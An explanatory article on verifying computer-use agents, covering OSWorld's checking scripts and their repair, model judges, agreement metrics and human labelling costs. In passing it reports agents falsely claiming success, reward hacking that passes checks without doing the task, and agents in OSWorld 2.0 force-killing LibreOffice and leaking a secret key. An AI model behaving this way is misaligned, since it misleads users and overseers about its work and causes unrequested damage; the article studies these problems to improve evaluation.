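# Checking whether computer-use agents did what they were told, and why human checking does not scale

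## What it means to verify an agent's run

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating software much as a person does, through the screen, the mouse and keyboard, a phone's touchscreen or sometimes a command line. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through menus, windows and forms until it concludes that it has finished. Verifying a run means deciding whether the agent did what the user asked. Developers need to make that decision to compare and train agents, often many thousands of times. A program can make it by inspecting the machine afterwards, or a person or a second AI model can make it by reviewing the record of the run.

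### What the agent does and what it leaves behind

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of desktop tasks that run on real operating systems inside virtual machines. One short task is to delete the cookies (small pieces of data that a website uses to recognise a returning visitor) that Amazon has stored in the Chrome browser. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and replies with a line of code that clicks at a given pixel, presses a key or types some text. The virtual machine runs the code, and the agent receives a new screenshot. To delete the cookies, the agent might go from Chrome's menu to its settings, then to the page that lists stored site data, then to a delete button. The run ends when the agent outputs DONE, when it outputs FAIL to mark the task as impossible, or when it runs out of steps.

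A phone task is similar. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) includes one in which the agent must create a timer for a given length of time, with the added instruction, "Do not start the timer." The agent sees a screenshot and a list of the on-screen elements. It can tap, long-press, swipe, type, go home, go back or open an app. When it thinks it has finished, it reports the task complete. If the user asked a question, it also gives the answer through a separate action.

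The record of one such attempt is a trajectory, or run. The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, write it as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where q is the instruction, each o is a screenshot, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning that the agent wrote down before acting. The machine itself does not appear in this record. Chrome keeps its cookies in a file on disk, and the last screenshot shows at most a settings page from which a reader can infer what happened to that file. The r entries are also a different kind of evidence from the rest, because they are the agent's own account of what it was doing.

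### Four questions inside "did it succeed?"

Suppose the user wanted a 20-minute timer. The runs below all come close, but a yes-or-no verdict would hide how they differ.

| What happened | Right end state? | Constraint kept? | Free of side effects? | Agent's claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer shows 20 minutes and is not running; agent reports completion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Timer shows 20 minutes at first, but is running; agent reports completion | duration only | no | yes | no |
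| Timer is correct, but the agent deleted an alarm on the way; agent reports completion | yes | yes | no | debatable |
| Timer shows 12 minutes; agent reports completion | no | yes | yes | no |
| Timer shows 12 minutes; agent reports that it could not set the time | no | yes | yes | yes |

The end state is the easiest of the four to determine, at least when the instruction is precise. Constraints are harder, because users care about some more than others. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they give most weight to the user's primary intent. They assume that someone who wanted a restaurant table will usually not mind which booking site the agent used, and will forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6. That default is sensible, but a user who named a particular site may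 have had a reason, and a stricter checker would fail the same run.

Side effects are a further problem because instructions rarely mention them. In one case that Rosset and colleagues describe, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart, which nobody had told it not to do. The Youtu-Agent Team count a run as a failure if it leaves an unrequested change that somebody would have to fix, but not if it only includes stray clicks that change nothing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead score "alignment" separately from task success. Under their guideline for rating model judges, a run can succeed at its task and still get the lowest alignment mark, for instance because the agent deleted mail that the user had only asked it to read. AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert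 labels, likewise labels success, side effects and needless repetition separately, as *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes.

So the mail-deleting run is a failure under one set of rules and a flawed success under another. Researchers measure a judge against gold labels, the human verdicts that they treat as the truth. A judge that faithfully applies one team's rules will therefore have some verdicts counted as wrong under another team's labels.

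The fourth question is whether the agent reports accurately on its own run. A false success is a failed run that looks complete or that the agent declares complete, like the 12-minute timer in the fourth row. The failure in the last row is much less dangerous because the user knows to try again. Sun and colleagues also fail a run in which the agent answers a factual question from memory alone, even if the answer is right, because they hold that the agent should have obtained or confirmed the fact on the machine.

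Verification can also cover how well the agent worked, as distinct from what it achieved. If a login wall stops an agent that did everything properly, Rosset and colleagues give it full credit for process but record a failed outcome. Below, "success" refers to the outcome unless otherwise noted.

### Three ways to check, and what each can see

A checking script is a program, usually hand-written for one task, that inspects the machine's state after the run and returns a score. For the Amazon task, it fetches the browser's cookie data and looks for Amazon's entries. For a text message, Rawles and colleagues' script searches the phone's message database for the right number and the right words. A script can also give partial credit. If the instruction was to turn on WiFi and open an app, each half is worth 0.5. When the underlying state is impractical to reach, as with the timer, the script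 reads the elements on the screen.

A script can check things the other two methods cannot, but only those its author thought to include. One AndroidWorld task tells the agent to delete all the events on a certain day, and the setup adds "noise" events to the calendar that should not be deleted. A script that checked only whether the named events were gone would pass an agent that emptied the whole calendar. Scripts also need access to the machine, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, they are useless for stored trajectories whose environment no longer exists.

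A person can read the full record of a run, including every screenshot, every action and all of the agent's reasoning. People also know the software and have a sense of what the user probably meant, so they can assess tasks with no single correct end state. But they normally see only the record, not the contents of the disk.

The third option is a judge, a vision-language model that decides from the instruction and the trajectory whether the agent did the task. Such a model takes images and text as input and produces text. A judge often gets less evidence than a person would. In the standard setup of Sun and colleagues, it receives the last five screenshots and the text of all the actions and reasoning. This is a direct judge, which gets all its input in one request. An agentic judge uses tools to choose which evidence to inspect.

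The Youtu-Agent Team give an example of a result that screenshots don't show. The user asks the agent to compress an image to under 600KB in GIMP, an image editor. The agent does so, but the file size never appears on the screen, so neither a model judge nor a person could tell from the screenshots whether it succeeded. A script could check by reading the file's size. For this reason, the team suggest using scripts and models together.

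### What the verdict is for

The most familiar use of verification is scoring. A benchmark gives an agent a few hundred tasks and reports the share it completed. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel in the total, so individual errors matter less than whether one kind outnumbers the other.

Developers also use verdicts to filter training data. They collect a large number of runs, keep those judged successful, and train a new agent to imitate them. If they keep a failed run by mistake, the new agent is trained to imitate the failure, whereas if they wrongly reject a successful run, they only have to collect another.

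In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A model whose verdicts supply the rewards is called a reward model. This is the most demanding use of a model's verdicts, because each verdict sets the reward for its own run, and low rewards shape the agent as well as high ones. If the reward model accepts runs in which the agent confidently claims to have finished work it hasn't, training will reinforce those false claims.

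### Measuring a judge

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. According to the gold labels, 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A judge accepts 38 of the successes and 18 of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | What it tells | Calculation | Value |
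|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (38 + 42) / 100 | 80% |
| Success recall (or recall) | share of true successes accepted | 38 / 40 | 95% |
| Fail recall (or specificity) | share of true failures rejected | 42 / 60 | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two recalls | (95% + 70%) / 2 | 82.5% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 38 / 56 | 68% |
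| Negative predictive value | share of rejected runs that truly failed | 42 / 44 | 95% |

Some researchers report the false positive rate, the share of true failures that the judge accepts. It equals one minus fail recall, so here it is 30%. A judge with low success recall is too strict, while one with low fail recall, like this one, is too lenient.

Accuracy alone can make a useless judge look better than it is. A judge that rejected every run here would be right about all 60 failures and score 60%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its 0% success recall and 100% fail recall, would be 50%, the same as that of any judge that always gives the same answer.

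Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The gold labels accept 40% of the runs and the judge accepts 56%. If the two were unrelated, both would accept 0.40 × 0.56 = 22.4% of runs and both would reject 0.60 × 0.44 = 26.4%, for a chance agreement of 48.8%. The actual agreement is 80%. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved:

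κ = (0.80 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula treats both raters alike, so it also works for two human annotators when neither is the authority.

The most important measure depends on the use. The Youtu-Agent Team prioritized precision and negative predictive value because their concern is training, where a developer can replace discarded runs but unreliable labels do lasting damage. In the example, a developer who kept all 56 accepted runs for imitation would train on 18 failures, about a third of the set.

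The judge accepts 56 runs out of 100, so using it for scoring gives a success rate of 56% when the true rate is 40%. The difference arises because it wrongly accepts 18 runs and wrongly rejects only two. Another judge with the same 80% accuracy could accept 20 of the 40 successes and none of the failures, which would give a success rate of 20%.

Nor is the inflation constant. If p is the true success rate, the judge reports

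p × success recall + (1 − p) × (1 − fail recall)

With the same two recalls, an agent that actually succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 36.5% of the time, while one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 82% of the time. The weak agent gains 26.5 points and the strong one gains two, because the weak agent has more failed runs that the judge can wrongly accept. Precision also changes with the agent, even when the judge stays the same. Only 26% of the weak agent's accepted runs would be real successes.

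If the two recalls are known, the formula can be solved for the true success rate: (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40. But the recalls have to be measured against gold labels on similar runs, and they may change with a new agent or a new kind of task. The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which 18 of the 56 accepted runs failed, which a developer would need to know to filter data or assign rewards.

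## Hand-written checking scripts: OSWorld and its repair

A developer who relies on a judge for individual verdicts first has to find out how often it errs. A checking script avoids this because someone who knows the task decides in advance what the machine should look like afterwards. The same final state always gets the same score, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. OSWorld is a good example of how much work checking scripts take and how often they go wrong, because its maintainers have published an account of the faults in their own scripts.

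### How an OSWorld task works

Xie and colleagues wrote 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and adapted 43 of them for Windows. Most involve common programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the mail program Thunderbird. Each task has an instruction and a configuration file that specifies how to prepare the machine and check it afterwards. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with a document already open, because people often ask for help at that point. Thirty are deliberately impossible, for instance because the user wants a feature that the program doesn't have. The agent earns the point on those by outputting FAIL.

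For the task of deleting Amazon's cookies, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

1. The host computer restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the virtual machine's complete state, and runs the setup commands in the configuration file.
2. The agent works until it declares that it has finished or runs out of steps.
3. The host runs any post-processing that the check needs, such as saving an open file or reopening a program.
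4. A "getter" function copies Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine to the host.
5. An "evaluator" function searches that data for Amazon's entries and returns 1 if there are none, or 0 if any remain.

The last two steps use neither the screenshots nor the agent's reasoning, so an agent that opened three wrong menus before reaching the right page gets the same score as one that went straight there.

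Other tasks need other getters. If the agent had to produce a table, the getter fetches its file along with a reference file from cloud storage, and the evaluator compares them. If the agent had to reach a certain screen, the getter reads the accessibility tree, a text description of the on-screen elements. If the right answer changes over time, like a paper's citation count, the getter looks up the current value on the web during evaluation. Some programs' data is hard to reach, so Xie and colleagues had to open debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player in advance, and they sometimes needed reverse-engineering tools, for instance to decrypt Thunderbird's account information.

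Programs store their data in so many ways that the scripts for the 369 tasks use 134 different evaluation functions. Nine computer science students spent over three months and about 1,800 hours on the benchmark: 650 hours on tasks in a single program, 750 on tasks that span several, and 400 on double-checking. Preparing the starting state took about an hour per task, and writing and testing the check took about two hours, or about 740 hours for all the checks.

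Each script's writer tried it on test cases, other people reviewed it three more times, and two colleagues who had not written the task attempted it. Xie and colleagues still expected the scripts to sometimes pass failed attempts and fail successful ones, and they left further testing to later work.

### 300 problems

XLANG Lab, a University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, put over 400 hours into four rounds of checks before the benchmark's release in April 2024. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the lab had nevertheless collected about 300 problems, many of them from companies running their own agents on the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Some ten people spent about two months on the repair. If they worked full time, that is around 3,000 hours, more than the benchmark took to build. The lab concluded, "Providing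 reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

In almost all of the lab's examples, an agent could do the right thing and still score zero. Many involve websites that changed. One task involved exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file (a plain-text table), but the site later dropped the export feature. Other sites changed their page structure, so scripts could no longer find the elements they looked for. Still others started blocking automated visitors.

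Another kind of failure came from timing during setup, before the agent had done anything. One instruction asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop "to where my cursor is located." The setup puts the cursor on the ninth line of a document by pressing the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor hasn't finished loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. The script can then mark the picture as misplaced even though the agent followed the instruction exactly.

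Other errors come from ambiguous instructions. A user might ask for a green background without specifying the shade. "Fill all blank cells" could refer to the whole sheet or only to the table. If the user asks the agent to turn off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable, it is unclear whether the agent should report success or declare the task impossible.

In other cases the instruction was clear enough, but the script's author had thought of too few ways to carry it out. A person asked to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document might select them one at a time or drag across both. Either method is fine, but only the second also changes the empty line between the paragraphs. Two spreadsheet formulas can also look different and always give the same result. One task asked for a custom background in VS Code, a code editor, and the authors had marked it as impossible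 because the built-in settings don't offer one. Some agents installed an extension that does. The original scoring would have given no marks to an agent that solved this task and full marks to one that gave up.

The lab mostly changed the scripts and kept the instructions where it could, so that scores would stay comparable. Some scripts now check a page's address instead of its internal structure. Others accept a range of shades, ignore a stray dollar sign in a currency column, or compare the result with several acceptable answers instead of one. Each of these changes lets the scripts pass correct runs they would have failed before. Some may also pass incorrect ones, since a script that accepts an approximate web address may accept the address of the wrong page.

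The lab's list depends on who complained, so we can't conclude from it that OSWorld's scripts erred only by being too strict. Developers have a reason to investigate when their agent does the task and scores zero, but they probably never notice when it gets a point it didn't earn.

### Epoch AI's audit

After the July 2025 repair, a researcher at Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed all the tasks except eight that need Google Drive, and a second researcher reviewed a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the 361 tasks still had serious errors, which they consider a normal rate for an AI benchmark.

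Their examples include scripts that are too strict and scripts that are too lenient. A task about rental cars in Boston asks for pickup "from the 10th to the 11th of next month," but the script also requires the time to be noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. In another task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit." The sheet starts at 260%, and the script checks only that the number has gone down, so an agent passes even if it zooms out to 10%, where the sheet is useless. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. One task asks for a median price, and the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI's researchers got 25.27.

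These errors matter more as agents improve. In 2024, when the best agent solved 12% of the tasks, a few dozen faulty ones made little difference to the overall picture. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of longer tasks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on the original OSWorld. On 361 tasks, that leaves about 60 failures. If 36 tasks have serious errors, and all of those errors cause correct work to fail, the benchmark could be responsible for more than half of the failures. That is an upper limit, since some of the faulty scripts are too lenient and the maintainers may have fixed others since the audit. Still, a difference of a few points between two leading agents is now weak evidence of which is better.

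Comparing scores over time is even harder. XLANG Lab says it changed instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update had affected most of them, and that the maintainers had since changed another 10%. About 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet. Fixing an impossible task raises scores even if no agent has improved, and a change to a website may lower them. XLANG Lab had also found that some users altered tasks in their own copies of the benchmark to get higher scores. It now offers to run agents on its own machines for a verified ranking.

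These faults also complicate any test that measures judges against the scripts, because when a judge and an OSWorld script disagree, the script may be wrong.

### OSWorld 2.0

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid many of these problems from the start. Their benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to read the employer's guidelines, find the amounts in receipts and bank records, recover the employee's details from an old report, and deal with an email that arrives halfway through and changes the situation.

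The expense portal in that task is a copy, one of 31 sites that the researchers built and host, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. The sites change only when the researchers change them, and they do not block automated visitors. A script can also read their contents directly, so for the expense claim it can retrieve the submitted form and uploaded files from the portal's records instead of interpreting a web page.

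Each task has a list of checkpoints, 27.25 on average, because a single yes-or-no result would reveal little about two hours of work. The script compares the final state with all of them in no fixed order, so the agent can choose its own route. The person who proposed a task usually also wrote its evaluation function. A coding agent then generates tests for the scoring code, two other people each complete the whole task by hand, and several leading agents attempt it. The researchers check those attempts for correct work marked as failed and incorrect work marked as passed.

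The people repairing OSWorld look for reward hacking, where an agent earns the points without doing what the user wanted. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. They also look for correct solutions that the script marks down, such as those with harmless formatting differences. When they can list the acceptable variations, they relax the check. Otherwise they tighten the instruction or drop the task.

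Scripts can't check some things, such as whether an email strikes the right tone, so a model decides those checkpoints by answering yes-or-no questions. These checkpoints make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. Yuan and colleagues compared four candidate models' verdicts with human verdicts on saved states from 20 tasks, and found that they matched on 93% to 98.5% of the checkpoints. They chose the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

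When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the top agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the original. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The choice of measure can change the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 with partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%).

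The more checkpoints a task has, the more likely the strict measure is to fail a flawless run by mistake. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, independently of the others, a flawless run would fail at least one of 27 checkpoints about 24% of the time. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the audits are meant to keep it low, but this risk is a good reason to look at both scores.

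Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, found tasks where they think the audits fell short. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in better grading methods. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, and the script makes a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker ones scored 1. This shows how little information the score carries, but it doesn't prove the script wrong, since the stronger model may have made a mistake. In their second example, which is more worrying, an agent that successfully schedules a meeting but gets the formatting or timing slightly wrong receives the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

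To keep scores comparable, Yuan and colleagues publish fixed releases of the tasks, websites and code, and put corrections in new releases. But scores are comparable only if everyone also uses the same model to grade the checkpoints that scripts can't handle. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a new agent on the June release, grades them with Qwen 3.7-Plus instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent also runs on Qwen 3.7-Plus, so the model grades its own work for part of the score.

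A script that inspects only the end state also can't show how the agent reached it. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs and found that in about a third of them the agent had bypassed the visible interface, for instance by using a hidden programming interface or forcing a program to close. In one run the agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. For some tasks the team added separate scripts that check for specific kinds of damage, such as a leaked password or a full disk. One covers a case in which an agent published a project online with a secret access key still in one of the files. That check works because someone anticipated the danger and planted a fake key.

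### What more labour cannot fix

With enough time, people can correct a wrong reference answer or add a missing solution. Two other limits remain however much time they spend.

One problem is that stored trajectories come without a machine for a script to inspect. Repeating the recorded actions on a fresh machine is unreliable, because the same clicks can land in the wrong place if a window opens a second later or a website has changed. Developers could save the whole machine after each future run, but a full snapshot takes up gigabytes, and a training project may produce many thousands of runs. Xie and colleagues decided against storing a full snapshot even for each starting state.

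The other limit is that some tasks have no success condition a program can look up. A script can confirm that a slide deck has ten slides and the right figures, but not whether the deck is persuasive or the layout looks amateurish. Sun and colleagues included open-ended tasks like this in their test of model judges because such tasks are common in real use. Sometimes the relevant state exists but a script can't access it. A benchmark's designers can read the records of a bank they built themselves, but not those of the user's real bank.

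Despite these two limits, scripts are still worth using for the many tasks where they work. The main obstacle for those tasks is that each script takes about two hours of skilled labour, which language models might reduce now that they are good programmers.

### Letting models write the scripts

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *EvoCUA* to train an agent at the Chinese company Meituan. They give a vision-language model a scenario made up of a type of user, a skill and some files, and the model writes an instruction, a reference answer and a checking script. The system immediately runs the script in a virtual machine and returns any error messages to the model, which tries again until the code works and passes a quality check.

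A script can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. Xue and colleagues therefore have an agent attempt each task and compare the script's pass rate with a reward model's. Where the two differ widely, people inspect a sample of the tasks, and if the script is at fault, the team adjusts the process that produced it. They generated tens of thousands of tasks this way, roughly a hundred times as many as OSWorld has. The agent they trained scored 56.7% on OSWorld, compared with 45.0% for the best previous open model.

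That is decent evidence that the generated scripts are useful, because the agent learned from checks that a model wrote and then did well on checks that people wrote. But the score reflects the whole training method, including the choice of starting model and how the agent learned from its failures. We can't infer from it how many of the scripts were wrong, since training can succeed despite a fair number of bad ones. A benchmark can tolerate fewer faulty scripts, because they directly affect the published score.

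Sun and colleagues generated Ubuntu tasks in a similar way when they needed more training data than their annotators could supply. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a screenshot of a prepared machine and a short tutorial on the program, and prompted it for three to five tasks. Each task came with its own check, usually a Python function that read files or command output and returned a score between 0 and 1. If no file contained the answer, the model could instead write a note on what a judge should look for, or combine a note with a function.

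Each batch then goes through four filters:

1. A second model reviews the quality of the tasks.
2. A similarity test removes near-duplicates.
3. A compile check rejects scripts that aren't valid code.
4. A runtime check executes each script to see whether it works.

Only the second model's review is likely to catch a script that runs without error but tests the wrong thing. No filter runs the script on both a correct result and a wrong one to check that it passes the first and fails the second. However, Sun and colleagues labelled their training data using the verdicts of several model judges, and their benchmark uses only tasks and labels from people, so their final labels do not rely on these scripts.

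Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 checks for office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering, then tested whether the checks would catch a serious error. Every check gave the reference answer full marks, which is the usual way to confirm that a check works. The researchers then changed the most important number in the deliverables from 38 tasks, an error that would make each document worthless to a client. None of the 38 altered deliverables failed. The score stayed at a perfect 1.0 in 25 cases. In the other 13, a check caught the error, but it was one of many, so the total fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

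The scripts had two faults. Most did not test the number that mattered, and those that did gave it too little weight. The second fault is easier to fix. Shi and colleagues recommend adding "hard gates," facts that the agent must get right to pass at all, and giving points for the rest. To address the first, they now test every new script on a deliberately damaged document before using it. The sample is small and comes from one company's tasks, and people who write scripts by hand can make the same mistakes, as the zoom task shows. Even so, a result of zero out of 38 makes it hard to trust a script just because it accepts the right answer.

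### Scripts compared with rubrics

Shi and colleagues also compared scripts with judges that score the work against a rubric, a list of separate criteria that each carry points. Their assessment of the two comes down to this:

| | Checking script | Model judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the same work twice | Same score | Score may differ |
| Cost | Low once written | High, since a large model has to process every run |
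| Layout, tone, quality of reasoning | Mostly out of reach | Within reach |
| Correct work by an unexpected route | Often fails | Can pass |
| Typical error | Fails good work on what it tests, ignores everything else | Gives credit for things it could not verify |

The judge gave three identical copies of one file scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a script gave all three the same score. In another test, the judge gave only 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text but left out the charts. The judge still marked the items about the missing charts as correct, while noting that it could not verify them. After a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

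Scale combines scripts with a judge. Professionals write the rubric, the company turns every item that a program can reliably test into a script, and the judge grades the rest. On items that the judge had passed, the scripts agreed with it 99.5% of the time. This comparison leaves out the items that the judge had failed, which are the ones that would reveal a script that is too lenient.

### What people still have to check

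The most important decision is what the script should test, which depends on what the user wants. Someone has to know that a client would forgive an odd font in a financial memo but not a wrong total. A model can suggest which facts a document must get right to pass, and it can generate hundreds of damaged documents to test the script. But if it overlooks a crucial number when writing the script, it may well overlook the same number when writing the test.

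People are also still the best source of solutions that the author didn't expect. Yuan and colleagues tried using a language model to propose tasks, but it often failed to anticipate other valid solutions, so they used it only to generate ideas. However, at the median of 1.6 hours per person per task, having two people complete each of the 108 tasks by hand takes about 350 hours, not including the time to fix the scripts.

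Xue and colleagues inspect only the tasks where the script and the reward model disagree, which takes much less human time but misses cases where both make the same mistake. If a script doesn't test the headline figure and the reward model fails to detect that it is wrong, the two agree and nobody inspects the task. Checking a random sample of the tasks on which they agree would catch some of these errors but take more human hours.

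## Human annotators: what careful labelling costs

Developers need people to check the runs that scripts can't, and to produce the gold labels for testing model judges. OSReward, a benchmark for these judges that Sun and colleagues released in July 2026, is a useful example because they published a count for nearly every stage of the labelling. Each item pairs a finished run on a website, an Android phone, Ubuntu or Windows with a human verdict on whether the agent did the task.

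### From 1,500 instructions to 1,019 gold labels

Annotators explored the prepared machines and wrote about 1,500 instructions. They could get ideas from AI tools or software manuals, but other annotators checked every draft and removed any that were ambiguous or impossible to answer on that machine. About 800 remained. One to three agents then attempted each instruction, using models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. An automatic filter removed runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when a website kept blocking it or the machine froze, which left 1,128 runs.

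Six graduate students in computer science labelled the runs. They had divided the platforms among themselves beforehand and spent time using the software. Three students independently reviewed each run on a website that replays it step by step. Each had to go through every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, choose a verdict and explain it in writing. For a success, they also rated how efficient the agent was and how closely it kept to the user's intent. For a failure, they tagged the kinds of error that caused it.

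All three readers agreed on 846 runs, or 75%, and their verdict was final. The other 282 went to senior review, where two experienced researchers examined each run together and could overrule the majority. Sun and colleagues also discarded 109 runs with quality problems at this stage, preferring to lose a run rather than force a label on it. The remaining 1,019 runs consist of 440 successes and 579 failures.

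When the team later assembled a harder subset, senior reviewers re-examined 373 of the runs and found that 18 of them (4.8%) still had the wrong label. The error rate among the other 646 is probably lower, because the team had picked the 373 for their difficulty, but Sun and colleagues report no similar check on the rest.

The three readings, the senior review and the later check took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per gold label. That doesn't include writing the instructions or preparing the machines.

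### How far three readers agree

If we pick two of a run's three readers at random, they gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time. This follows from the share of unanimous runs. When all three agree, every pair agrees, and when they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs does:

0.75 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.833

Krippendorff's alpha corrects such a figure for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does, but it works for any number of raters:

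α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. In the final set, 43% of the runs are successes, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 49% of the time. The readers differed 16.7% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.66.

Sun and colleagues report an alpha of 0.797, which they call "calibrated" without explaining the calibration. The ordinary formula can't produce this figure from their raw agreement of 83.3%. With two possible verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance is at most about 50%, so alpha would be at most 0.67. The raw agreement is safer to compare with other studies.

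The disagreement rate also gives a rough idea of how accurate one reader is. Suppose every run has a right answer and each reader independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two readers then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 16.7% means e is about 9%. The true error rate would be higher if readers tend to misjudge the same runs, and lower if much of the disagreement came from the 109 runs the team threw out. Still, a single careful reading seems to be right only about nine times in ten, roughly as often as the best model judge that Sun and colleagues tested (89.7%). The gold labels are more trustworthy than that because several people worked on each one.

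### What a training run would need

Three readings of each of the 1,128 runs make 3,384 readings, so each reading took at most about 14 minutes on average if all 800 hours went to them. The true average must be lower, because some of those hours went to the senior reviewers.

Reviewers for *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks recorded by professional annotators, took a similar amount of time. They spent 212.5 hours on 850 items, or 15 minutes each. But their job was fairly narrow. They checked a recording against the instruction for a slightly different task and classified the mismatch. Two other reviews of the same recordings took 1.7 and 1.2 hours per recording. The median item has 121 steps, so 15 minutes is a low estimate for judging long desktop work from scratch.

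Now consider training. Sun and colleagues describe a modest bout of reinforcement learning with 200 updates to the agent, where each update uses 16 tasks and 16 attempts at each:

200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts

At 15 minutes each, that is 12,800 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than six years. This assumes that a single person reads each run once, with no second opinion or senior review, and that nobody needs training or breaks. More careful labelling takes much longer:

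| Kind of check | Time per run | Hours for 51,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One quick reading | 15 minutes | 12,800 |
| OSReward's whole labelling process | 47 minutes | about 40,200 |
| The longer of AgentHorizon's full reviews | 1.7 hours | about 87,000 |

Annotators could save some time by reading all 16 attempts at a task in a row, because they would only have to work out once what a correct result looks like. Even if that halved the time, the quick reading would take 6,400 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the full 12,800 hours would cost $256,000. Sun and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 could produce the same verdicts for about $4,000.

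Hiring more people doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent changes after every update and can't make its next attempts until the previous ones have their rewards. Each update needs 256 verdicts, which take 64 hours of reading. With 64 annotators on duty, training would still stop for an hour 200 times, a total of five working weeks.

People can still label a sample of the runs to check whether a model judge has gone wrong. Labelling 500 runs at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours.

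### What annotators miss

Rosset and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, tested how annotators respond to a model's opinion after forming their own. Browserbase managed the annotators, who practised on ten runs with known answers. At least two annotators then labelled each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In the first, blind stage, they saw the task, the run and a list of criteria without scores. In the second, they saw the verdict and reasoning of the team's own model judge, the Universal Verifier, and said whether they agreed.

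The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on the outcome (16.6%). Of these changes, 33 moved towards the judge's verdict, including 31 from success to failure, and one moved away from it.

One annotator explained several of these changes. In one task, the user wanted a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent found the right page and extracted the names, but never gave the user the list. In another, the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, but chose a car that was not the cheapest on the screen. In a third, the agent listed plausible-sounding services at UPS locations, and the annotator accepted them from general knowledge, although no screenshot showed them. The annotator had been giving agents credit for a sensible method and overlooking a mistake at the end.

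These examples look like genuine corrections, since the annotator could check the screenshot for a cheaper car. But some of the 34 changes may be deference. The annotators knew the judge's verdict, and agreeing is easier than working out why a confident explanation is wrong. Almost every change brought the annotator's label into line with that verdict, which we would expect if the judge was usually right, but also if the annotators usually deferred to it.

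The study has no comparison that would separate correction from persuasion. The researchers could have asked some annotators to reread the run without help, since a second look alone may uncover mistakes. They could also have shown some annotators a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict and counted how many accepted it. Correction seems the better explanation for most of the changes because the annotator's examples are so specific, but without such tests we can't say how many of the 31 new failures were real.

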